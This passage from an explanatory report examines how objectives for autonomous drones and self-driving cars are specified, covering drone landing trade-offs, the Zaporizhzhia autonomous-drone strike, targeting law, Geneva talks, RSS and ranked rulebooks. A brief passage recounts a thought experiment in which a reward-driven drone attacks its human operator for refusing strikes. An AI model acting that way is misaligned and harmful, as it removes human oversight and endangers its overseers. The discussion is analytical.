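The objective can also count the aircraft and its cargo, which are together worth $M$ dollars and survive any landing but not a fall. At the US figure of $11.6 million per death, the expected cost is then $5,800 for the square and $q(29{,}000 + M)$ for the field. The table assumes $q$ is 10 percent.

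| Value of aircraft and cargo | Cost of choosing the square | Cost of choosing the field | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $5,800 | $2,900 | Field |
| $20,000 | $5,800 | $4,900 | Field |
| $100,000 | $5,800 | $12,900 | Square |

If the cargo is worth more than $29,000, the drone lands among the shoppers to protect it, although this doubles the expected number of deaths. Nobody in the square has agreed to that, and an engineer who added a modest-looking term for lost equipment might not realise it could have this effect. To avoid this, the designer could have the drone compare the danger to people first and count property only when the two sites are about equally safe.

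A donor heart would be a harder case, because the patient might die if it were lost. The designer would have to decide how much risk people in the square should bear for a stranger.

Even with a good objective, the drone's choice depends on its estimate of $q$. If the true chance of failing to reach the field is 25 percent, the square is safer, but a damaged drone may not be able to estimate $q$ well enough to tell 10 percent from 25. A designer who distrusts the estimate could have the drone assume a higher value of $q$, but the drone would then land in the square more often.

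### What the rules accept

American and European rules limit different parts of this calculation. The US rules for flying small drones over people, in Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, mainly limit how badly a drone could injure someone. Apart from very light drones and those with a full airworthiness certificate, a drone must not be able to cause a worse injury than a rigid object that delivers 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy. The limit rises to 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) for drones that stay away from open-air crowds. The Orlando drone had about 200 joules of energy when it hit the boy. The comparison is rough, because a drone can deform on impact and pass on only part of its energy, but it explains why a show with such drones depends on keeping people from underneath them.

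The European Union's method for riskier flights, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, starts from a target for $E$ of no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. It assigns each operation a risk class based largely on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. The class helps determine how much safety evidence the operator must provide.

Such a target limits the overall danger from flying but does not determine where a particular drone should land. If the delivery drone has its motor emergency once in 1,000 flight hours, always choosing the square leads to one death in 2 million hours, and always choosing the field leads to one in 4 million. If nothing else goes wrong, both are within the European target, so an operator could meet it with a drone programmed to prioritize its cargo over the people in the square.

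## Armed drones that select their own targets

Unlike a delivery drone, which endangers people on the ground only when something goes wrong, an armed drone does damage when it works as intended, so somebody also has to decide what it may hit. With most armed drones, a person chooses the target. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone that seems to have chosen its own target killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia.

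### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The main account is Kramer's New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and that, once close, it chose its own exact target, most likely propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* relays that it failed to get round a building near the station. It hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

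Investigators said that the drone had no antenna for communicating with an operator and that none of the half-dozen drones in its group sent radio signals. This suggests that nobody was steering it by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need steering either. The claim that it selected a target therefore depends on evidence from its software. Ukrainian officials said they had read the code and found the categories of object that the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

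All of this evidence comes from one side in a war. Officials showed the Times two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike. The claim about the propane tanks is an inference from the code and the planned destination.

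An analyst quoted by Kramer called these the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. Autonomous drones may have killed people before then. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement that autonomous drones killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier, after operators set them to destroy everything they encountered.

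### What "match a trained category" leaves out

The simplest objective that fits the investigators' description is to attack whichever object $x$ near the destination has the highest match score:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\, m(x),$$

where $m(x)$ is the software's confidence that the object belongs to the category. The real code may contain more than this, but nobody has reported that it does.

Suppose a drone's objective is to attack the object most likely to be a tank. This objective has no term for people nearby. If the software assigns a 95 percent probability of being a tank to an object with twelve people beside it, and 90 percent to an object with nobody near it, the drone attacks the first.

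It also has no term for the chance of missing. Let $h$ be the probability of hitting the target, and let $N_{\text{hit}}$ and $N_{\text{miss}}$ be the expected civilian deaths in each case. The expected harm is

$$H = h\,N_{\text{hit}} + (1-h)\,N_{\text{miss}}.$$

Attacking a target with nobody around it can still endanger civilians if the drone's route passes homes. With $h = 0.7$, $N_{\text{hit}} = 0$ and $N_{\text{miss}} = 3$, the attack kills 0.9 civilians on average, but the match score is the same as if it killed none. Even crude ground-risk estimates for delivery drones include the people under the flight path, which the match score does not.

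The objective also does not depend on whether anybody still wants the attack. The petrol station was 14 km from the front line, more than eight minutes away at 100 km/h. In that time a bus could pull up at the pumps or a ceasefire could begin, and without a control link nobody could call the drone back. The omission was probably deliberate. Hindustan Times explains that an enemy can jam a control link or use it to find the operator.

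The crash into the wall was a navigation failure. With perfect perception and control, the drone would have cleared the building, and the three people sheltering there would probably have survived. But it would then have attacked the fuel tanks at a petrol station, regardless of who was filling a car there. Whether that counts as a specification error depends on what its operators wanted.

### A bad objective or a bad aim

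Uber, Waymo and Cruise changed their software after it endangered people, because the cars had done something the companies did not want. A military that mistakenly left civilians out of a drone's objective would also change its software, perhaps by adding a term for people nearby or a rule to abandon the attack if anyone came close.

If the people who wrote the objective did not care about civilians, an objective that ignores civilians matches their wishes, so there is no specification error to fix. An engineer could offer them a term for harm to bystanders, but they could set its weight to zero. Better engineering might even make things worse by helping the drone reach the tanks.

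The public evidence does not show which of these happened in Zaporizhzhia. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects, such as pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. That makes an innocent omission harder to believe. But Kramer reports that the reasons for choosing these targets are unclear, and an operator might argue that a petrol station also fuels army vehicles. There would be stronger evidence against an innocent omission if the operators saw the result and kept using the same objective.

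In either case, people chose the petrol station as the target before the drone took off. A pilot flying the same drone at the same tanks by remote control would have endangered largely the same people. Autonomy removed a last chance for someone to check the target and call off the attack, which matters only if that person would have done so.

### Why the legal tests are hard to encode

A military may sincerely want its drones to obey the law of armed conflict. The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Software can learn to recognise a lorry, but a potential target's legal status often depends on facts that camera images don't show. A propane tank is normally civilian, and becomes a lawful target only if it contributes to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

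A person's legal status can also change. In Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out that a combatant may surrender or be wounded after a weapon is activated but before it strikes. The law then protects that person, even though they may look almost the same to a sensor.

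Even a very good classifier makes many mistakes where lawful targets are rare. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 vehicles in a town are military, and that the software labels 98 percent of each kind correctly. It flags about 10 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so two-thirds of the vehicles it would attack are civilian.

Proportionality is harder still, because it prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A programmer might try to write it as

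$$H \le kA,$$

where $A$ is the military advantage and $k$ is the amount of civilian harm that one unit of advantage can justify. $H$ can at least be estimated in deaths and injuries, however roughly. $A$ has no unit. Destroying a fuel tank may matter a great deal on the eve of an offensive and hardly at all a month later, and a drone looking at the tank cannot tell which it is.

The programmer could score advantage from 0 to 10 and set $k$ at 0.2. An attack with a score of 5 could then go ahead with up to one expected civilian death, and an attack with a score of 10 with up to two. The law specifies neither the scores nor the 0.2. Knox and colleagues suggested money as a common unit for driving, but it does not help much here because a delayed offensive has no agreed price.

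The lack of a common unit does not prove that a machine must judge worse than a person, because human commanders lack one too and still have to decide. But a commander can consider the particular attack and explain the decision afterwards, whereas a fixed $k$ applies the same judgement to thousands of attacks that its author did not foresee. A fixed $k$ would also be hard to test, because there is no agreed set of right answers to compare it with.

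If $H$ is practically zero, a designer can show that the harm is not excessive without calculating the advantage. Gisel says that the risks have remained relatively limited for warship defences that automatically fire at incoming missiles, which have identifiable signatures and arrive over the open sea. The ICRC (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and banning those that target people directly. These rules would exclude a propane tank at a petrol station as a target, but not a battle tank in an empty field.

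This makes distinction much easier to encode, but the designer still has to limit harm to people nearby. Gisel gives the example of a weapon that searches for enemy radars and finds one on infrastructure that civilians also use.

### Human selection and hurried approval

The usual answer to these problems is to have a person choose the target. An operator may know about the offensive, recognise a surrender or notice a queue at the pumps, and can make a judgement that nobody has managed to write down. Both armies in Ukraine routinely use drones that work this way. The operator chooses a target a few seconds before the strike, and software then steers the drone to it, even if jamming cuts the link.

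That argument is weaker when software proposes the targets and a person only approves them. Hindustan Times cites reports by +972 Magazine and the Guardian that Israel has used a system called Lavender in this way. The Israeli military disputes this and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

Speed makes the problem worse. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites the Guardian's account of media reports that the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, so the claim is third-hand. At that rate, an officer would have 3.6 seconds per decision if working alone, or six minutes if a hundred officers shared the work, so the figure means little without the number of staff.

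Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors let 10 through. If hurried reviewers catch only 10 percent, they let 45 through, and each of those attacks has a human approval on record. More time would not help much if the reviewers see only the information that misled the software. People can also get simple questions wrong, as the remote assistant in Austin did when asked about a school bus.

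A drone rewarded only for destroying targets loses reward whenever a human refuses a strike. In 2023 a US Air Force officer described a thought experiment in which a drone attacked its operator for this reason. He first presented it as a real simulation, but later said the Air Force had never run one.

Some experts quoted by Kramer argue that future weapons should be required to have AI, because an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. A drone that can recognise a crowd could indeed turn away from it, but only if its objective includes a reason to do so. The objective "match a trained category" does not include one.

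### What Australians chose for an armed drone

Surveys often find that the public opposes autonomous weapons, but most of them let people support human control without giving up anything for it. In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024, *AI and Society*), 1,980 Australians had to choose how to spend a limited budget on improving two machines, a minesweeping submarine and a drone that drops bombs. The budget covered at most about a quarter of the options.

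The basic drone found and struck targets by itself and hit the intended target 98 percent of the time. Participants could add any of seven features that fitted the budget.

| Feature | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decisions | 28% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% |
| Adapter for spreading seeds | 18% |
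| Swarm mode | 10% |

Human-assisted decisions were about as popular as the average option. The shares add up to 193 percent, so participants chose about two features each, and the average feature got about 28 percent. The 72 percent who did not choose human-assisted decisions were not necessarily rejecting human control. The result also depends on the prices that the researchers set, and a cheaper version might have attracted more people.

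Participants were more sharply divided than the average suggests. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues sorted them into three groups by their choices. Nobody in the largest group (58 percent of participants) chose human-assisted decisions, while almost everybody in the smallest (19 percent) did. Many who wanted human assistance feared mistakes, and one worried that the drone might attack "a party boat or something".

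By default, the submarine detonated a mine when its confidence in the identification reached 99 percent. Below that level, 61 percent of participants required it to ask permission. Only 7 percent wanted it always to ask, and 31 percent added no human control. Participants often explained that a mistake deep underwater was less likely to hurt anyone. The percentages for the two tasks are not directly comparable because the formats and options differed, but the written reasons suggest that people's demand for control depends on who might be harmed.

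Before the design tasks, 33 percent of participants said they did not support autonomous technologies that can detect and strike a target, including 25 percent who made an exception for machines that do it better than humans. The 25 percent therefore objected partly because of performance, but a hit rate of 98 percent does not show whether the intended target was lawful.

The study is good evidence that simple questions hide trade-offs. It is weaker guidance on what an armed drone's objective should be, because it asked Australians about a drone meant to protect Australia and did not ask the bystanders, who are the people who might be near the drone's targets.

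### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Better specification cannot fix a harmful purpose, so the remaining remedies, including international law, are outside the machine. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade before meeting in Geneva from 16 November 2026.

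An expert group's draft from December 2025, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), allowed the use of autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law, including the rules of distinction and proportionality, and referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group agreed on a final version by consensus in September 2026. Its chair says in a United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that this version requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them. Austria complained that important paragraphs had disappeared at the last minute. Russia said that states should decide the forms of control for themselves. That would let an operator treat a very quick approval as enough.

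The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Decisions need consensus, so any member could block an agreement. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate".

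Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" (both quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). A binding treaty remains possible, but for now the mandate places no new limit on drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

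A treaty would also be hard to enforce. Hindustan Times points out that a drone whose operator picks the target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that picks its own. The two differ in their software and in what the operator did, which inspectors might have to work out from wreckage. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the software only because nobody had encrypted it.

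## Ranked rules, safe distances and the sharing of risk

In the weighted sums described in earlier sections, enough progress, comfort or cargo can outweigh danger to a person. Researchers have tried to prevent this by setting minimum distances that a car must keep regardless of its other goals, by ranking rules instead of weighting them, and by accounting for how a manoeuvre divides risk among the people nearby.

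### A safe distance from the car in front

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The limits are based on the duty of care, a legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS turns this principle into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or force its right of way. It must be careful where it cannot see far, and it must avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

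RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, provided that other drivers stay within stated limits. It does not promise that the car will never be in one. Forbidding every position where the car could not avoid being hit would amount to "staying in the parking lot", because a car surrounded by others on a busy highway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it.

The rule against hitting a car from behind leads to a minimum following distance. Suppose the car in front, travelling at $v_f$, suddenly brakes at its hardest rate, $f$. It stops after

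$$\frac{v_f^2}{2f}.$$

The car behind, travelling at $v_r$, takes a time $\rho$ to respond. In the worst case it is accelerating at $a$ until then, and afterwards it brakes at its guaranteed rate, $b$. It stops after

$$v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b}.$$

If $b$ is smaller than $f$, the gap between the cars is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. The minimum safe distance is therefore the difference between the two stopping distances, or zero if that is negative:

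$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2f}\right).$$

If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres. The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, covering 10.4 metres and reaching 21.5 m/s. If its guaranteed braking is 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop, so the minimum safe distance is about 43 metres. With guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², it needs another 38.5 metres, and the minimum falls to about 24 metres.

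The rear car must respond as the formula assumes whenever the gap becomes unsafe. If it does, it will provably never hit the car in front. A collision cannot happen while the gap is safe, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the response either restores a safe gap or stops the car in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. The proof applies only to cars that move as the model assumes, so the paper also describes a way to test simulated cars against the formal model.

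The proof does not determine which values to use in the formula. The table shows how much they matter at 20 m/s. Its last column gives the most cars one lane could carry if each were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

| Guaranteed braking of the rear car (m/s²) | Hardest braking expected from the front car (m/s²) | Minimum distance (m) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 24 | 2,500 |
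| 6 | 9 | 27 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 8 | 43 | 1,500 |
| 4 | No limit | 68 | 1,000 |

The last row assumes that the front car can stop instantly. That is the safest assumption, but it cuts the lane's capacity by more than half compared with the first row. An engineer who chooses 8 m/s² for the front car accepts some risk that it will brake harder, so that the lane can carry more traffic. Choosing these "reasonable" values therefore involves the same kind of judgement as choosing a collision weight. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

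The guarantee can fail if an assumed value is wrong. If a car assumes it can brake at 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4 m/s², it may follow at 24 metres and, in the worst case, hit the stopped car in front at about 12 m/s (28 mph). RSS allows different values for wet roads and snow, but the car has to recognise the conditions.

Sogokon and colleagues relay the criticism that RSS focuses on avoiding blame instead of avoiding accidents. The fifth rule partly addresses this criticism, because it applies no matter who created the danger. In San Francisco, a human-driven car threw the pedestrian in front of Cruise's robotaxi, but under that rule the robotaxi would still have had to avoid her if it could. A more basic limitation is that RSS only rules out unsafe actions, so the car still needs an objective for choosing among the safe ones.

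### Rules in order of priority

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A rule about speed might count the seconds the car spends over the limit. A rule about collisions might count the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking can lower the score even when the car cannot avoid a crash, an incentive that Uber's emergency rules in Tempe lacked.

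A rulebook is a set of these rules with priorities between them. If every rule has its own rank, the car compares outcomes on the top rule first and uses the next one only to break a tie, as in alphabetical order.

The designer can also leave the order of some rules open. An outcome $x$ is then at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that $y$ violates more. When neither outcome is at least as good as the other, the manufacturer may choose between them. A regulator could therefore fix only the priorities it cares about.

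Suppose a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. It can wait behind, pass within its lane and leave 0.6 metres of space, or cross the line and leave 1.5 metres. The car should leave the cyclist at least 1.5 metres (the clearance rule), stay in its lane (the lane rule) and not remain stuck (the progress rule). A rule against collisions ranks above all three.

| Order of priority | Road ahead is clear | Car coming the other way |
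|---|---|---|
| Progress, clearance, lane | Crosses the line | Squeezes past |
| Progress, lane, clearance | Squeezes past | Squeezes past |
| Clearance, progress, lane | Crosses the line | Waits |
| Clearance, lane, progress | Waits | Waits |
| Lane, progress, clearance | Squeezes past | Squeezes past |
| Lane, clearance, progress | Waits | Waits |

Only the order "clearance, progress, lane" makes the car behave like a considerate driver in both situations. The first order looks just as good if engineers test only on an empty road. If the designer ranks progress first and leaves the other two rules unranked, the manufacturer may choose between crossing the line and squeezing past the cyclist, so the cyclist's safety depends on that choice.

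Censi and colleagues tested a similar choice with a stationary vehicle in place of the cyclist. Their planner crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane keeping, and passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher. Both rulebooks ranked getting past the obstacle first, which makes sense for a parked vehicle because waiting behind it achieves nothing. With a cyclist, the same priority would make the car squeeze past whenever it could not cross the line.

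### When a tiny gain outweighs everything else

Under strict ranking, any improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If the top rule is to minimise the risk of a collision, a car will stay parked whenever driving would add to that risk, even by one in a billion. Most of the reward functions in the audit had the opposite fault, because they scored a trip ending in a crash above staying parked.

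The usual remedy is a threshold. Censi and colleagues score clearance as

$$\max(0,\ C_0 - l),$$

where $l$ is the distance to the obstacle and $C_0$ is the distance the designer considers sufficient. Every distance of $C_0$ or more scores zero, so the car can use lower-ranked rules to choose among them. In the same way, a designer could treat any collision risk below one in ten million per kilometre as zero. The car would then set off, but the designer would again have decided how much danger to accept for the sake of getting somewhere.

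A threshold also creates odd behaviour just below it. If $C_0$ is 1.5 metres and the road has room for only 1.49, the car will wait behind the cyclist indefinitely to avoid a shortfall of one centimetre. The designer might tell the car to ignore differences of less than 10 centimetres, but this can make its choices go round in a circle:

| Option | Shortfall in clearance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 cm | 60 s |
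| B | 6 cm | 30 s |
| C | 12 cm | 0 s |

B beats A because the difference in clearance is too small to count and B is quicker. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because its clearance is 12 centimetres greater, which is enough to count, so the preferences form a circle. Rounding every distance to a fixed step would remove the circle, but a car could still wait indefinitely to gain one centimetre if that centimetre moved it into the next step.

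Rulebooks can still involve weights, because designers may combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. nuTonomy did this with penalties for changing lanes close to a junction and for turning away from the lane's direction, and changing their relative weight changed the car's path. The company's software had about 15 rules for a limited area. The company estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals. Ranking the groups is still an improvement on one large weighted sum, because no amount of comfort in a lower group can make up for an injury in a higher one.

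The order itself can be contentious. In one experiment, researchers fed a car's planner false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards the car, one of them in its own lane. The car could not stop in time at the braking rate they allowed. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to slow down before impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked higher, it planned to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way at a higher speed. The second ranking protects the company from blame but makes the collision more violent, and if fault always ranks first, the planner will make the same choice however much worse the injuries would be.

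Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers. They prove that a manufacturer can settle priorities the rulebook leaves open, combine rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any preference it already contains. A government could therefore publish a basic rulebook and let companies fill in the rest.

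However, the guarantee covers new rules only if they are added at the bottom of the ranking, and rules learned from accidents often belong near the top. For instance, Koopman's rule against moving after a collision until the car has located everyone at risk belongs above the rule about clearing the road. Putting it there would reverse some of the old preferences, so engineers would have to check the car's behaviour again.

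### Dividing the risk among people

A planner can also treat the distribution of risk as part of the objective. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built one that generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path poses to every road user. The risk to person $i$ is

$$R_i = p_i H_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a collision and $H_i$ is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from US crash data and depends on factors such as speed, mass and the angle of impact. It leaves out age, gender and damage to property.

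Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more in a collision. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the planner's formula gives a change in speed of 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and only 0.5 m/s for the car. A planner that counts only the risk to its own rider will therefore give little weight to avoiding pedestrians.

The cost of a path combines several terms. With $n$ road users, the first is the average risk:

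$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i.$$

The second is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, which measures inequality:

$$J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|.$$

The third is meant to protect the worst-off person. It takes the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and raises it to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1:

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}.$$

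A fourth term reduces the weight on the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they are breaking a traffic rule. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this is fair and would discourage pedestrians from stepping out because they know the car will stop. They never let the reduction reach 100 percent, but even a partial reduction would have applied to Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing outside a crosswalk. They also point out that a careless pedestrian differs from one running for their life, and a car cannot easily tell them apart.

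The planner adds costs for comfort and travel time, but only for paths that meet all its requirements, which include a maximum acceptable risk. If a path for overtaking a cyclist exceeds that maximum and the car can stay behind, the planner rules out overtaking. If no path meets the requirements, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and minimises the risk cost alone. The maximum acceptable risk is a threshold like those in a rulebook, and the paper leaves its value for society to decide.

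### What the simulations found

In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner, which weighted the principles equally, with a selfish planner that minimised only the risk to its own car and a standard planner that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. Their planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner, but it exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the car, because a collision hurts them more.

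The simulated crashes support this result less clearly. Total harm to other road users was similar under the new planner and the selfish one, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in the risk model. The comparison of risks also used the same model whose risk estimates the new planner was built to minimise, so, as with planners trained on a benchmark score, it mostly shows that the planner lowered those estimates. The simulated traffic did not react to the car, and the researchers left out the responsibility term.

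### An overtaking manoeuvre on which the terms disagree

Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road with a stone wall on the far side and no other traffic. The risks below are invented and in millionths. Passing slowly keeps the car beside the cyclist for longer, which makes a collision ten times as likely but a fifth as harmful.

| Manoeuvre | Rider's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average risk | Difference | Worst possible harm |
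|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed, midway between cyclist and wall | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Normal speed, closer to the wall | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Low speed | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0.1 |

The first manoeuvre is best on the average, the second on equality and the third on the worst-off term. That term is meant to protect the worst-off person, but the third manoeuvre doubles the cyclist's risk compared with the first, because the term ignores how likely the harm is.

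The terms have equal weights but not equal influence, because the worst possible harm is a number like 0.5, while the risks are a few millionths. The exponent $\gamma$ shrinks the harm term. With $\gamma = 10$, a harm of 0.5 becomes about 977 millionths, which is still much larger than the other terms, so the planner passes slowly. With $\gamma = 18$, it becomes about 4 millionths, and the planner drives closer to the wall. The choice of exponent therefore determines how the car treats the cyclist, though few people outside the team would notice if it changed.

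The equality term can also reward what philosophers call levelling down. Suppose the car could raise the rider's risk from 1 to 5 without making the cyclist any safer. The average would rise from 3 to 5, but the difference would fall from 4 to 0, so the sum of the two terms would fall from 7 to 5. The planner would count this as an improvement although it helps nobody. With any number of people $n$, raising the lowest risk by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta/n$ to the average and takes $2\delta/n$ off the inequality term, so levelling down lowers the weighted sum whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on the average. There is no sign that this happened often in the simulations, since the risk to the car stayed about as low as under the selfish planner. It would still be easy to prevent, either by lowering the weight on equality or by rejecting any path that makes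 somebody worse off and nobody better off.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) builds on this work with a planner that can switch between different road users' perspectives when it minimises risk. This could help designers see how risky a manoeuvre is from a cyclist's perspective, for example, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each perspective.

### Crash dilemmas and the Moral Machine

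Public debate about these choices has mostly concerned a rarer kind of decision, in which a crash is unavoidable and the car's software determines who is hit. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2016) reports six online surveys about such cases. Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save more people and wanted others to buy them, but preferred for themselves cars that would protect their passengers regardless of the harm to others. They also opposed laws that would require cars to sacrifice passengers in this way, and were less willing to buy a self-driving car under such a law. The researchers warned that regulation could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

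In 2018, Awad and colleagues published the results of the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which visitors chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. The game collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. According to MIT News, the strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, many people over a few, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included many in Asia.

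German law forbids car makers to act on that last preference. The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) called for a strict ban on distinguishing between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It put human life above animals and property and rejected offsetting one victim against another, but allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Germany later wrote part of this into its Road Traffic Act. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), as amended to November 2023, requires driverless cars to give human life the highest priority and forbids them to weigh lives by personal characteristics when they cannot avoid endangering somebody.

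The ban is easier to defend than the survey preference. A manufacturer has no right to assign older people a lower value in advance just because most players would save a child. A ban is also simpler to implement, because a car with no category for age cannot misclassify anyone by age. A car that cannot identify what it is about to hit, like Uber's in Tempe, could not apply a ranking of victims.

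In *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (Robohub, 2015), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued that dilemmas are overhyped, and that a car should usually drive carefully enough to avoid them, or to stop quickly if they arise. For emergencies, he suggested weighting simple rules such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in the lane. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), Charisi, Dennis and colleagues also doubted that choosing whose death to avoid was the most important problem to solve. The Ethics Commission likewise wanted cars to drive defensively so that critical situations would not arise.

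The overtaking example shows why ordinary choices matter more than dilemmas. If a fleet overtakes ten million cyclists a year, and driving closer to the wall reduces the chance of hitting each one from 10 in a million to 8, that choice prevents 20 collisions a year. It may be a long time before any car in the fleet faces a real choice between two victims. The surveys are still useful, because the selfishness seen in them also affects ordinary driving. Geisslinger and colleagues think that users should have some say over the weights in their planner. The findings of Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that many riders would then protect themselves more by putting cyclists at greater risk.

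### What German law requires at a solid line

The same German law also covers when a car may break a traffic rule. If a driverless car can continue only by violating traffic law, it must stop in the safest place possible with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor and sends the data the supervisor needs to decide whether to approve it. For example, if crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van would be illegal, the car may not decide on its own to do so.

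This ranks the law above progress, but lets a person decide on exceptions so that the car isn't stuck forever. Waiting for the decision causes a delay, and a stopped car can itself be a hazard. The supervisor may also be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus in Austin. The German law provides some protection against this by requiring the car to check any manoeuvre a supervisor specifies, and to refuse it and stop if it would endanger anyone.

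### "Careful and competent" as an objective in words

Britain has so far expressed its main standard only in words. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely.

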